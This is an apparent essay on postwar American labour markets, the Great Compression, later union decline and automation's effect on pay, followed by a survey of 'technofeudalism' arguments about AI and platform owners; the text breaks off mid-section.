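A GM contract set the wage for a job, but workers also needed to know who would get the better jobs and who would be laid off in a slump. In *Internal Labor Markets and Manpower Analysis*, Doeringer and Piore describe how this was settled in American workplaces of the 1960s. They define an internal labour market as an administrative unit, such as a factory, in which rules determine pay and who does which job. Outsiders can enter only at certain points, called ports of entry, usually at the bottom. The firm fills the jobs above by promoting people it already employs.

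Suppose a department had five jobs, from sweeper to senior machine operator. When the senior operator retired, the four people below him each moved up a step, and the firm hired a new sweeper. A man who had run the same machine at another company could not apply for the top job. In a slump, the firm usually laid off the newest people first and recalled them last.

Managers had job ladders too, but these gave less weight to seniority and more to ability, and many middle managers had an unwritten guarantee of employment. In the building trades and on the docks, the union usually decided who could enter, and it tried to share out short jobs fairly among its members.

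Both sides had reasons to accept these rules. Firms wanted to keep workers they had trained on their own machines, and older workers had less reason to hide their skills from trainees when they knew the trainees could not take their jobs. Union members benefited because seniority decided who was sacked, where a foreman might have picked the people he disliked.

Doeringer and Piore acknowledge that they can't prove the rules were rigid, because nobody had measured what each factory would have done without them. They note that job ladders in the steel industry had lasted since the late nineteenth century, through large changes in technology and demand, and that managers complained of inefficient rules they felt unable to change. This evidence is suggestive, but a rule that managers complain about may still benefit the firm overall by helping it keep trained workers.

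Job ladders made workers more dependent on their employer the longer they stayed. For example, a 50-year-old operator might earn $2.20 an hour after 25 years in one plant, when other plants would start him at the bottom, on $1.70. A 25-year-old with a year at the same firm might earn $1.75. The younger man would lose 5¢ an hour by leaving. The older man would lose 50¢ an hour, his place in the order of layoffs and the chance to build up a larger pension. His outside option b is no higher than the younger man's, but his wage is much further above it. In a 1939 Gallup survey, members of union households were already more likely than others to say that they would struggle to find a job as good as the one they had.

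Seniority rules also gave the most prestige to the workers who would lose the most by leaving, whereas Emerson thought that groups give the most to the members who could most easily leave. Ordinary pay rose so quickly that a machine operator in the early 1970s earned more, after inflation, than most managers had in 1950, according to Levy and Temin. They also note that the share of Americans who called themselves middle class rose from 37% in 1952 to 44% in 1964.

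Some economists had called such arrangements "industrial feudalism" because employees had something like a property right in their jobs and would lose it by moving. A Bohemian serf who ran away also lost his farm and inheritance. But a car worker could resign without anyone's permission, and no other employer had to send him back.

### How far pay gaps narrowed

In 1940, an American man at the 90th percentile of earnings made about 4.3 times as much as a man at the 10th percentile. By 1950 the ratio had fallen to about 2.9. *The Great Compression* (Goldin and Margo, 1991) gave this change its name and studied it with census records, which first included wages in 1940. Gaps narrowed between people with different schooling, experience and occupations, and also between people who were alike in all three. *Revisiting the Great Compression*, a 2018 study with much larger census samples, found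 largely the same pattern.

The census does not record the exact wages of the very highest earners, so *Top Earners and the Great Compression* (Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco, 2024) uses tax records from 1918 onwards. The best-paid 1% of wage earners received between 8% and 10% of all wages throughout the 1920s and 1930s, with no lasting downward trend, and their share fell during the Second World War.

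Part of this fall in inequality came from a change in how income was classified. The corporate tax rate began to rise sharply in 1938, and many businesses became partnerships to avoid the tax. Managers who became partners counted as self-employed instead of salaried, so they dropped out of the wage statistics even if their incomes had not fallen. Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco estimate that earlier research overstated the fall in inequality in the 1940s by about 30%. The rest of the fall was real and came mostly from rising wages at the bottom.

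After 1950 the gaps mostly stayed narrow but did not close much further. Levy and Temin's figures for men aged 35 to 44, in 2005 dollars, show the typical high-school graduate's yearly pay and benefits rising from $24,145 in 1950 to $46,994 in 1973, and the college graduate's from $34,235 to $70,512. The college graduate earned 1.4 times as much in 1950 and 1.5 times as much in 1973. The richest lost ground relative to the high-school graduate. The median income among the richest 1% of tax returns fell from 6.8 times his pay in 1950 to 4.7 times in 1973.

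Levy and Temin divide the median full-time worker's pay and benefits by average output per worker, and call the result a "bargaining power index". It stayed roughly level from 1950 until the late 1970s, so pay roughly kept pace with output. Despite its name, the index can't show whether bargaining power was the reason. It would fall if employers began to need ordinary workers less, even if workers were as well organised as before.

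### Unions, schooling or growth?

To measure what unions contributed, Farber and colleagues needed to know who had belonged to them. The official American survey of workers did not ask about membership until 1973, when unions were already in decline, but Gallup had asked since 1937.

From the 1940s to the 1960s, people in union households had less schooling than other people. Around 1960, each extra year of schooling made someone about five percentage points less likely to live in a union household. Union households had 10% to 20% more income than similar non-union households, and the advantage was larger for people with less schooling. Incomes also varied much less among similar union households than among similar non-union ones. Unions therefore gave extra income mainly to people who would otherwise have had less than average.

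The researchers then calculated how income would have been distributed if union households had earned the same as comparable non-union ones. The Gini coefficient for household income fell by 0.053 between 1936 and 1968, and unions account for 0.0125 of that fall, or 23%. Unions account for 80% of the narrowing between poor households and those in the middle, but only 18% of the narrowing between the middle and the well-off.

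This calculation assumes that the people who joined unions were otherwise like those who did not, and that unions changed nobody else's pay. Both assumptions are doubtful. Employers with well-paid union jobs could choose the best applicants, so some of the extra income may reflect ability. Unions may have raised pay elsewhere, because other employers feared that their own workers would unionize, or lowered it by leaving more people to compete for non-union jobs. Studies of workplaces where a union narrowly won a vote have also found little effect on wages. Farber and colleagues reply that a close vote suggests that workers there expected little from a union, so the result is weaker evidence about GM.

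A comparison of states helps separate the effect of unions from that of war production. The Wagner Act and Second World War defence contracts increased union membership most in states that already had the industries they affected. Inequality fell more in those states, and membership stayed higher. The Korean War also brought defence contracts, but without the rules that promoted unions, and neither membership nor inequality responded in the same way. War production alone is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier changes.

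Goldin and Margo give the War Labor Board some credit for the compression, but they think much of it came from strong demand for unskilled labour while the number of educated workers was growing quickly. American secondary schools had expanded greatly from the 1910s. Goldin and Katz (1999), in *The Returns to Skill in the United States Across the Twentieth Century*, found that an extra year of schooling raised pay more in 1914 than in 1939. As more people could do office work, a clerk's pay advantage over a labourer shrank. In *Long-Run Changes in the US Wage Structure*, Goldin and Katz attribute a substantial part of the narrowing between 1910 and 1950 to falling pay gaps between levels of education.

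McGurk and Khachaturov attribute the postwar middle class to the scarcity of people who could do cognitive work. Goldin and Katz instead describe educated people becoming less scarce, which narrowed the pay gap between them and other workers. Both could be true, since demand for educated workers was also rising, but only the second explains why the gap narrowed.

The supply of educated people changes slowly, as each generation leaves school, but much of the compression happened in a few years of war, when labour was short and the board controlled pay. This timing favours institutions over schooling as the explanation for the sudden change. It is harder to explain why pay gaps did not reopen once the controls ended. Goldin and Margo point to the continuing supply of educated workers, while Levy and Temin point to unions, the minimum wage, high taxes on top incomes and public pressure on employers.

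Levy and Temin cite the 1964 tax cut as evidence that public pressure restrained executives' pay, which did not surge even though the top tax rate fell sharply. Two years earlier, Kennedy had publicly attacked the steel companies over a price increase until they withdrew it, and executives may have expected similar treatment if they gave themselves large raises. This is only one episode, and it doesn't explain why factory workers' pay stayed close to that of clerks.

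Judging by these figures, schooling did more to narrow the gap between college graduates and everyone else, while unions did more to bring low earners closer to the middle. Farber and colleagues calculate that unions explain only about a sixth to a fifth of the fall in college graduates' advantage. Fast growth made raises affordable and reduced resistance to them, but it doesn't explain why the median worker received a steady share of the gains, since output per worker has also grown strongly in later decades without the same result.

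### Membership in Japan, citizenship in Sweden

Ronald Dore, a British sociologist, compared two Hitachi factories in Japan with two English Electric factories in Britain in *British Factory – Japanese Factory* (1973). In the British plants, a man thought of himself mainly as a fitter or an electrician, and his pay depended on the local rate for that trade. Hitachi hired young men straight from school, trained them, moved them between jobs, and expected to keep them until they retired. Their pay depended on age, length of service and their superiors' view of their work.

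A Hitachi worker's pay started low and rose steeply, and few other large firms would hire him except at the bottom, so leaving in mid-career was expensive. His union contained only Hitachi employees, so it could not play one employer off against another, and a strike that ruined Hitachi would ruin the union's members too. From 1955, Japanese unions partly overcame this weakness by making wage demands together each spring.

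Dore thought that the Japanese system had grown out of late industrialisation and that Britain was slowly moving towards it. Even in Japan, however, the system covered only perhaps a third of workers. Hitachi could promise its regular employees job security because it also used temporary workers and subcontractors, who lost work first in a slump.

Sweden relied less on employers. From 1948 it paid the same basic pension to all older citizens, whatever work they had done, and from 1955 it had compulsory national health insurance. A Swede who lost his job kept his health insurance, whereas a laid-off American could lose his. Swedish unions also tried to keep pay from depending on how well a particular employer was doing. If a weak firm could afford to pay 80 for a job and a strong one 120, the unions would ask both for 100. The weak firm might close, and the strong one would have 20 left to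 expand with, while the government paid to retrain the people who had to move.

These rights raised what a person could live on without a particular employer (b in the formula). That probably didn't raise pay much, since the Austrian workers with better unemployment benefits earned almost nothing extra. More clearly, the rights made losing a job less dangerous. American unions had to win the same protection one company at a time, and could lose it the same way.

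### The people outside

The Wagner Act did not cover farm and domestic workers, and neither did the first American state pensions in 1935. These jobs employed more than half of Black workers at the time. Congress extended state pensions to many farm and domestic workers from 1950, but not the right to organise.

Unions included many Black industrial workers, though not everywhere on equal terms. Farber and colleagues found that around 1960 non-white people were about ten percentage points more likely than white people in the same state to live in a union household, and that from the 1940s to the 1990s union membership raised non-white families' incomes by more than white families'. But unions were weak in the South, where many Black Americans lived, partly because white elites there fought hard against efforts to organise Black workers. In the early 1960s more than a hundred local unions,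 mostly in the South, still explicitly segregated their members.

Seniority rules also prolonged the effects of past discrimination. In many plants, seniority counted only within a department. A Black worker whom managers had put in the foundry might have fifteen years there, but if he moved to a better department, he became its newest member and the first to go in a layoff. Following the rules could therefore be enough to keep him in the foundry.

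Women often had fewer opportunities for promotion, or none. Many car plants kept separate seniority lists for men and women. Large Japanese firms expected women to leave when they married, and the Irish civil service required it until 1973. A wife could get health cover and a widow's pension through her husband's employer, but this made her dependent on both the firm and the marriage.

Migrant workers had some of the weakest positions. Between 1942 and 1964 the Bracero programme brought Mexican men to American farms on short contracts with particular employers, and a man who left his employer could face deportation. While the programme lasted, many migrant farm workers in California could not freely change employers, although Doeringer and Piore give migrant farm labour there as their best example of a market without administrative rules, where competition sets the wage. West Germany's early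 work permits for recruits from Italy, Turkey and elsewhere also usually tied them to one employer for the first year.

### What members gave up

After 1948 the UAW stopped asking for a say over prices and investment. Unions accepted that managers would decide what to make and how, and in return they negotiated over how those decisions affected their members. They won detailed local rules about who could do which job, but a worker with a complaint about the speed of the line had to file it in writing and wait. Levy and Temin describe a growing backlog of such complaints, and frustrated members whose leaders were busy with pensions and insurance.

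The ban on strikes also had a drawback. Jason called the 1950 contract a welcome victory but thought its five-year term was dangerous. The Korean War partly proved him right, since by 1952 the union wanted better terms and had no contractual right to them. Reuther argued that a long contract had to be a "living document", and GM agreed to reopen the 1950 one in 1953, though it could have refused.

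In *The Organization Man* (1956), William H. Whyte, an editor at *Fortune*, reported on company trainees, executives and the families of Park Forest, a new suburb near Chicago. He thought that managers had stopped believing in individual effort and looked to the group for ideas, approval and a sense of belonging. In his account, a man who disagreed with his company assumed that something was wrong with himself. Whyte wanted people to resist large organisations more, not to leave them, and he added an appendix on how to cheat on the personality tests that firms gave to applicants.

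Whyte's evidence comes from interviews and observation among educated, upwardly mobile men, so it is a poor guide to life on an assembly line. A junior executive had more reason to conform than a car worker, who had a union representative and a written contract if he annoyed his foreman. The executive had only the unwritten guarantee and his superiors' good opinion.

Pensions exposed union members to the failure of their employer. In December 1963 the car maker Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, where the UAW had negotiated a pension plan in 1950. The company had not put enough money into the fund to cover its promises. Retired workers and those aged 60 or over with enough service got their full pensions. About 4,000 workers aged between 40 and 59, who had worked there for nearly 23 years on average, got about 15% of the pensions they had earned, and another 2,900 got nothing.

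## Why the postwar settlement weakened

Studebaker's workers lost their pensions because their employer was failing, but from the late 1970s the position of many American workers weakened even at firms that were doing well. Unions shrank, hourly pay rose more slowly than hourly output, and middle-wage jobs became scarcer.

The latest union figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Output and pay per hour come from *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions. The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for work. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) gives it up to 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) has the newest quarter. The economist David Autor's count of middle-paid occupations covers sales, office, production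 and machine-operating jobs.

| United States | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who belong to a union | 20.1% in 1983 | 10.0% in 2025 |
| Output per hour (1948 = 100) | 217 in late 1979 | 419 in early 2026 |
| Typical worker's hourly pay and benefits, after inflation (1948 = 100) | 191 in late 1979 | 255 in early 2026 |
| Labour share, businesses other than farms | 63% in 2000, 56% in 2018 | 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 |
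| Middle-paid occupations' share of jobs | 60% in 1979 | 46% in 2012 |

Between the start of 1973 and the start of 1995, output per hour rose 19%, but the purchasing power of typical workers' pay fell 3%. Typical workers are those without supervisory duties, about 80% of private-sector employees. Output per hour grew by about 2.4% a year from 1948 to 1979 and by 1.4% a year afterwards, so pay would have grown more slowly even if it had kept pace. But typical pay growth slowed much more, from 2.0% a year to 0.6%.

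Typical workers' pay began to lag output about twenty years before the labour share of income fell. That share stayed close to 63% from 1985 to 2000, so most of what typical workers missed in those years went to better-paid employees. After 2000, income also shifted from employees to owners. Any explanation of the whole period has to account for both changes.

The size of that later shift depends on how one counts people who are both workers and owners. Statisticians have to decide, for example, how much of a self-employed person's income is pay. *Stansbury and Summers on the declining bargaining power of labor* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that labour's share has not really fallen if the gains of talented founders count as a return on their work. Counting them that way would raise labour's measured share without raising the typical worker's income.

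### Five explanations

Automation of routine tasks is the best explanation for the decline in middle-paid jobs. Computers can follow explicit rules, so they could take over much of a bookkeeper's work decades before any machine could clean a hotel room or manage a company. David Autor and David Dorn tested this in 2013 by comparing local labour markets across the United States. Places that had specialised in routine work adopted computers faster, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service jobs such as cleaning, catering and care. Earnings there grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale. The share of workers in middle-paid occupations also fell between 1993 and 2010 in all 16 European countries that researchers compared, which suggests a common cause across rich countries. But computers can't be the whole cause, because Zsófia Bárány and Christian Siegel found that middle-paid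 Americans had been losing ground since the 1950s, as work moved from factories to services.

Imports hurt employment in particular places. Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that Chinese competition explains about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007. They also compared trade and automation across the same local markets, and found that total employment fell where Chinese imports competed with local factories, while the mix of jobs changed without a fall in total employment where routine work was common. This is good evidence that trade and automation are separate causes. But Chinese imports grew mainly after 1990, when typical pay had already lagged for more than a decade.

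Stansbury and Summers, in *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, mainly blame workers' loss of power. They estimate that the extra pay workers got from a union contract, a large employer or a well-paying industry fell from 12% of net value added in American non-financial companies in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s. That drop is large enough to account for the whole fall in those companies' labour share. Union membership among private-sector employees fell from over a third in the 1950s to 5.9% in 2025. Stansbury and Summers also blame shareholders who pressed for higher profits and managers who became more ruthless.

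Outsourcing also helped weaken the settlement. A bank that employs its own cleaners may find it awkward to exclude them from its clerks' health plan. A cleaning contractor has no clerks with better benefits, so it doesn't face that pressure. Arindrajit Dube and Ethan Kaplan estimated in 2010 that outsourced janitors in the United States earned 4% to 7% less than comparable in-house janitors, and outsourced guards 8% to 24% less. The extent of outsourcing is hard to track because American statistics count a contractor's cleaners in the contractor's industry, not the bank's.

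Rising profits and share prices could also mean that a few dominant firms face less competition. Researchers who hold this view point to higher markups, measured as the ratio of a company's sales to its costs. Stansbury and Summers reply that markups would also rise if workers lost bargaining power. A company that sells goods for 100 and spends 60 on pay and 20 on materials has a markup of 1.25. If it cuts pay to 50, its markup rises to 1.43, although its prices and rivals are the same as before.

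Unemployment helps to tell the two explanations apart. If workers' loss of power made labour cheaper, the economy should be able to run at lower unemployment without rising inflation, while many models of monopoly predict the opposite. American unemployment did fall to very low levels before 2020 with little inflation, and it fell most in the states and industries where the extra pay shrank most. Other evidence counts against Stansbury and Summers. Autor and colleagues reported in 2020 that the labour share fell mainly because sales moved to firms that already spent little of their revenue on wages, whereas a general loss of worker power should have cut the share at the typical firm. A Marginal Revolution post adds that desperate workers should have accepted jobs quickly, but hiring was slow in the recovery after 2009. The post suggests that employers had become more aware of how much workers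 differ, and hired more carefully because they could judge a worker's quality only on the job. In reply to such questions, Stansbury and Summers accept that closer monitoring of employees may have lowered pay, and count it as part of ruthless management.

The remaining explanation is law and policy. The Economic Policy Institute's *The widening productivity-pay gap* attributes the split between pay and output "near-entirely" to deliberate decisions. Governments let inflation erode the minimum wage, tolerated high unemployment, cut taxes on top incomes and did little as employers grew more hostile to unions. The best support for this view is that, from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, union membership fell by almost the same proportion in sectors with very different exposure to trade and new technology. It also fell faster in the United States than in most other rich countries. But "near-entirely"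 is too strong, since middle-paid jobs also became scarcer in countries that made different policy choices.

### Machines aimed at the jobs that pay most above the outside option

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) links automation to the loss of extra pay. Some jobs pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere because of a union contract, a licence, or an employer who pays well to keep staff careful. This extra pay, called a rent, gives the employer an additional reason to automate.

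Suppose workers of equal skill earn $20 an hour in a warehouse and $27 in a car plant, where a contract keeps pay up. A machine could do either job for $24 an hour. The warehouse keeps its workers, because the machine would cost more. The car plant buys the machine and saves $3 an hour. The worker it replaces moves to the warehouse, where she adds $20 an hour to output and earns $7 less. The economy now spends $24 an hour on a machine to release labour worth $20, so it is $4 an hour worse off, which is her loss of $7 minus the plant's gain of $3.

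If the machine cost $15, the plant would save $12, she would still lose $7, and the economy would gain $5. The plant compares the machine's cost with her $27 wage, but the economy gains only if the machine costs less than the $20 she can produce elsewhere.

She and the plant would both be better off if she stayed for $23. The model rules this out by treating rents as fixed. This assumption is reasonable where a contract sets one wage for everyone, or where managers fear that lower pay would lead to careless work. If pay could adjust fully, the waste would disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore looked for signs that workers had moved out of high-rent jobs.

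Acemoglu and Restrepo's "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality" compares 500 groups of American workers, sorted by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. It estimates the share of each group's tasks that robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery took over between 1980 and 2016. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few. When one group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its average pay fell by about 20% relative to the other's.

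For every 10 percentage points of its tasks that a group lost to machines, pay fell by about 16% among the group's lower earners and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the 99th percentile, pay fell by about as much as it did among the lower earners, perhaps because machines could not do those jobs. If machines had only reduced demand for the group's work, pay should have fallen by a similar proportion throughout the group. The larger fall between the 70th and 90th percentiles fits a loss of the group's better jobs. Automation therefore narrowed pay gaps within the groups it hit, even as it widened the gaps between groups.

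Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this by identifying high-rent jobs from pay differences between industries and occupations, pay lost after layoffs, and quit rates. Quit rates help because people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. By each measure, automation moved workers out of high-rent jobs. On average, the jobs they lost had paid about 35% more than they could have earned elsewhere, as the car plant does in the example. The effect seems to have been strongest in the early years, which makes sense if firms automated the highest-rent jobs first.

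By their estimate, automation accounts for 52% of the growth in pay gaps between groups since 1980, and a fifth of that came from lost rents. Over the 36 years, cost savings from automation raised productivity by about 3%, but pushing people into less productive jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of the gain. The productivity estimate is much less secure than the evidence on pay because it assumes that every kind of automation cut costs by 30%, a figure that comes from industrial robots. The gain would be larger if office software saved more than that.

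### Lower pay with no machine installed

Automation can also hurt people who keep their jobs. In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, Leduc and Liu (2023) build a model in which the option to automate weakens workers' bargaining power even when the employer never uses it.

In the weaver's example, her work was worth 100 to the workshop owner, she could live on 40 without the job, and an even split of the surplus gave her 70. That assumed the owner would get nothing if she refused. Suppose instead that he could rent an automatic loom and clear 20 a year from it after costs. Without an agreement she would have 40 and he would have 20, so the surplus from agreeing falls from 60 to 40, and she gets 40 plus half of that, or 60. Her pay drops by 10 even though the owner hasn't rented the loom and her work, her alternatives and her half share of the surplus are the same.

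In the full model, a company with an empty post first learns what it would cost to automate it. If the cost is low enough, the company installs the machine and withdraws the post. Otherwise it advertises for a worker, and if nobody suitable appears, it can consider automation again the next quarter. The chance to automate later makes an empty post more valuable, so the company loses less when a candidate turns it down. It also encourages companies to create posts. The threat of automation can therefore raise employment while holding down pay.

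Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. The fitted model implies that companies automate about 10% of unfilled posts each quarter. This share rises in booms, when workers are hard to find and could otherwise ask for higher wages. In the model, without the threat of automation, the number of vacancies per unemployed person would have varied 36% less relative to wages.

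An earlier version of the model addressed the long decline in labour's share. According to the San Francisco Fed, the share would have been about 59.5% in 2018, rather than about 56%, if automation had stayed at its average level. Automation would then account for half of the fall since 2000. This is at best a rough guide, because the figure comes from a simulation and Leduc and Liu's later version concentrates on booms and slumps.

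There is less direct evidence on the threat. Leduc and Liu found that when computing equipment became cheaper, industries more exposed to automation had larger falls in real wages, along with more vacancies and less unemployment. The result held when they accounted for union membership and for jobs that firms could move abroad. But firms also buy more computers when prices fall, so the figures combine the effects of the threat and of actual automation. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used a national survey and an index of how easily machines could do each job, and found that the threat lowered pay. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, and experience added less to pay in the threatened occupations. Both results make sense if the threat lowers pay most where workers have extra pay to lose.

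The Austrian benefit reforms improved workers' outside options but barely changed pay, so it isn't obvious that improving employers' outside options would lower it. Machines could still affect pay if each side's main threat is to hold out. The Flint strikers won because GM could make few cars while they occupied its plants, and a company with machines that can do the strikers' work can hold out longer.

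### How far the explanations are compatible

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of automation, workers' rents (pay above what they could earn elsewhere) are fixed, so the firm replaces the worker. Leduc and Liu's model instead lets pay adjust completely, so the worker can keep the job by accepting less. Each assumption could hold in different workplaces, but Arnoud finds that the threat of automation has more effect where unions are strong, which suggests that unions sometimes accept lower pay too.

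Economists disagree more sharply about unions. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, concluded that weaker unions and greater market power played no major role in American wage inequality. Stansbury and Summers give lost worker power the leading role, but they mainly explain how income moved from employees to owners. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain pay gaps among employees, so the two claims conflict much less than they seem to.

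The estimates also overlap, so adding them up would count part of the fall in the labour share twice. Automation accounts for half of the fall in the San Francisco Fed's simulation, and the loss of extra pay accounts for all of it among non-financial companies in Stansbury and Summers' calculation. Both could be right, because automation was one way firms stopped paying extra. Stansbury and Summers accept that technology affects firms' outside options, and that workers could not have claimed a share of profits if firms had faced perfect competition.

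Germany helps to separate the effects of technology from those of institutions, because it installed more robots per worker than the United States and gave employees more say. In 2024 about half of German employees worked in firms with a collective agreement, down from about three quarters in western Germany in the late 1990s. In the United States, unions represented 11.2% of employees in 2025. The economist Byambasuren chose Germany to study how the threat of robots affects employers' power over pay, partly because bargaining arrangements there differ between regions and occupations.

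Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues followed German workers from 1994 to 2014. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new jobs in business services made up for the loss. Robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many changed occupation but stayed with the same employer. Manufacturing employment fell because factories hired fewer young people. In the regions with the most robots, output per worker rose but the labour share fell. German institutions seem to have protected the people who already had jobs, but they did not stop owners from getting a larger share of income.

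They did not stop outsourcing either. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder found that when German firms moved catering, cleaning, security and logistics work to contractors, pay in those jobs fell by about 10% to 15% compared with similar jobs that stayed in-house.

### Owners, professionals and service workers

McGurk and Khachaturov depicted the economy that followed the postwar settlement as an hourglass, and the American evidence mostly fits. Stansbury and Summers cite an estimate that 43% of the rise in share values between 1989 and 2017 came from income moving from workers to shareholders. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*, wages at the 90th percentile grew by 1.1% a year from 1979 to 2025, nearly twice as fast as typical pay.

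At the bottom of the labor market, the share of working hours in service jobs grew by about 30% between 1980 and 2005, after decades of being flat or falling. Machines could not yet do these jobs, but the jobs were not well paid because almost anyone who had lost a factory or office job could take them. Automation can therefore lower pay even in jobs that machines cannot do, because the workers it displaces compete for them.

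The economist Paul Krugman thinks this concentration of income will make AI more harmful. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), he argues that the progressive taxes and strong regulation of the 1950s and 1960s would probably have limited the damage. He describes concentrated wealth as both a cause and a result of policies that favour the rich, which would make the postwar rules hard to restore. His political argument is plausible, but nobody can test how a 1950s economy would have handled AI.

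The tie between employee and firm also loosened. The pay advantage of large firms over small ones has shrunk, and Steven Davis and colleagues found in 2019 that private equity buyouts largely erased the extra pay at target firms. Outsourcing also took away the entry-level jobs from which workers could move up within a firm. A sweeper who could once have hoped to become a senior machine operator now often works for a cleaning company that has no such job.

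Company pensions declined too. In 1980, 38% of private-sector employees were in a plan that promised a set pension, and by 2008 only 20% were. Most employers that still offer a pension now pay into an account that belongs to the worker. Workers keep the account when they change jobs. They also keep it if the company fails, which Studebaker's workers could not do. But they bear the loss if the stock market falls just before they retire.

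## The claim that an AI economy is feudal

A worker who owns his pension account depends less on one employer than Studebaker's workers did. Several writers argue that he now depends on the owners of online platforms and AI systems, and call this order feudal.

The strongest version of the claim compares the owners of digital platforms and AI systems to feudal lords. A lord did not need to farm, because he controlled land that other people needed and could charge them for using it. Today someone who makes phone apps needs Apple's store, a small shop may need Amazon or Google to find customers, and a company that wants the most capable AI needs the data centres and models of a few suppliers. These owners can charge for access whether or not they help to produce anything, and leaving gets more expensive the longer a customer stays. If machines come to do most of the work, access to them could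 matter as much as access to land once did.

### What each writer means by feudal

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, popularised the idea in his 2023 book *Technofeudalism*. In the WIRED interview *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), he said that "profit drives capitalism, rent drove feudalism". He compared Apple's 30% commission on apps to ground rent.

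His later essay, *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism* (2026), makes a narrower claim. Varoufakis argues that "cloud capital" is new, by which he means networked machines that make nothing for sale but change what people do. He denies that the world is returning to the Middle Ages. In his example, a household comes to trust a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa because it is useful, and the assistant then recommends an electric bicycle. Amazon did not build the bicycle, but its algorithm decided which sellers the household would see, and it keeps up to 40% of the price if the household buys. But Varoufakis counts Amazon's server rentals and OpenAI's subscriptions as ordinary capitalist sales. He also rejects the popular idea that personal data is the new land, because if it were, a law giving people property rights over their data would end the whole system.

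The political theorist Jodi Dean uses the word much more broadly. In *Capital's Grave*, Dean (2025) lists four features of what she calls neofeudalism: public power split up among private owners, new lords and serfs, the decline of places outside the rich centres, and a constant fear of catastrophe. Her serfs include drivers, cleaners, nannies and care workers. Like Marx, she thinks that when industry needs fewer workers, many of the others become servants. Her evidence is that 70% to 80% of jobs in rich countries are in services, but that figure includes surgeons, teachers and accountants, so it is a poor measure of how many people live by serving the wealthy.

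Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, means something different again by feudalism. He asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or surpass people at every kind of mental work, would bring an economy in which ownership of AGI decides who has economic power. In his basic equations, every kind of labour and capital earns what it adds to output. The owners of AGI get rich because it is productive, and nobody pays them for permission to work or finds it hard to leave. This could happen in a perfectly competitive economy, so he describes concentrated ownership more than lordship.

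On the right, the urban theorist Joel Kotkin is mainly concerned with political power. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), he compares tech owners and elected leaders to the barons who confronted King John at Runnymede. He says that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. He seems to be comparing a company's stock market value with a country's annual output, and neither measures power over a government.

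The idea has supporters on both the right and the left. Varoufakis had not imagined that Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, would embrace his book. The journal Historical Materialism describes an alliance between technofeudal theory and the French left-wing party La France Insoumise, which draws on the economist Cédric Durand's version of the idea.

The table applies three of the definitions to cases that the writers do not all discuss themselves.

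| Case | Varoufakis | Dean | Stiefenhofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple takes 30% of an app's sales | Feudal | Feudal | Not by itself |
| A firm pays a monthly fee to use an AI model | Capitalist | Feudal, if the firm depends on the owner | Not by itself |
| A rich family hires a nanny | Capitalist | Part of a feudal servant economy | Not by itself |
| AI does most of the work and a few people own it | Not by itself | Feudal, if the rest end up serving the owners | Feudal |

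The writers disagree about every case, so evidence for one version of the claim may not support another. Renting out AI infrastructure, the example many readers would think of first, is not feudal by the best-known definition.

### Lords and platform owners

A medieval lord ran his own court and had a say in his villeins' marriages. A platform owner also makes and privately enforces rules, decides who appears at the top of a search, and can remove a seller altogether. Varoufakis argues that app makers fear removal from Apple's store as peasants feared eviction, though Apple needs no bailiffs. But Apple's power covers only a person's dealings with Apple, so it cannot fine someone who has stopped using its store or control marriages in his family.

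Lords also had political power of their own, and whether tech owners do is disputed. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) reports that when several of them stood near Trump at his inauguration in January 2025, some observers saw billionaires taking over the state, while others saw them offering it tribute. Medieval barons did both, so calling the scene feudal does not help decide who was in charge.

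### Land and AI infrastructure

The economist Duncan Foley compares the owners of patents and popular songs to the owner of a waterfall, who controls something scarce that other people need and collects a share of what they produce without doing any work. The critic Evgeny Morozov replies in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) that Big Tech does a great deal of work. He reports that research and development spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. By 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in a single year. Unlike England's fields, chips soon go out of date and have to be replaced every few years.

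Varoufakis accepts this point about investment. He argues that the size of their existing audience protects the owners, because a newcomer might have to spend several times as much as the first company did before earning anything. He thinks this is why Elon Musk bought Twitter instead of building a rival. The salmon weirs of the Northwest Coast are a better comparison than a lord's fields, because people had to build them and a few families already held the best sites for them.

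### Serfs, users and workers

Lords held on to serfs for their labour. Platforms also want their users' labour, because people make them more valuable by writing reviews, posting videos and correcting recommendations without pay. Varoufakis calls these users "cloud serfs", and he calls low-paid workers directed by algorithms, such as Uber drivers, "cloud proles".

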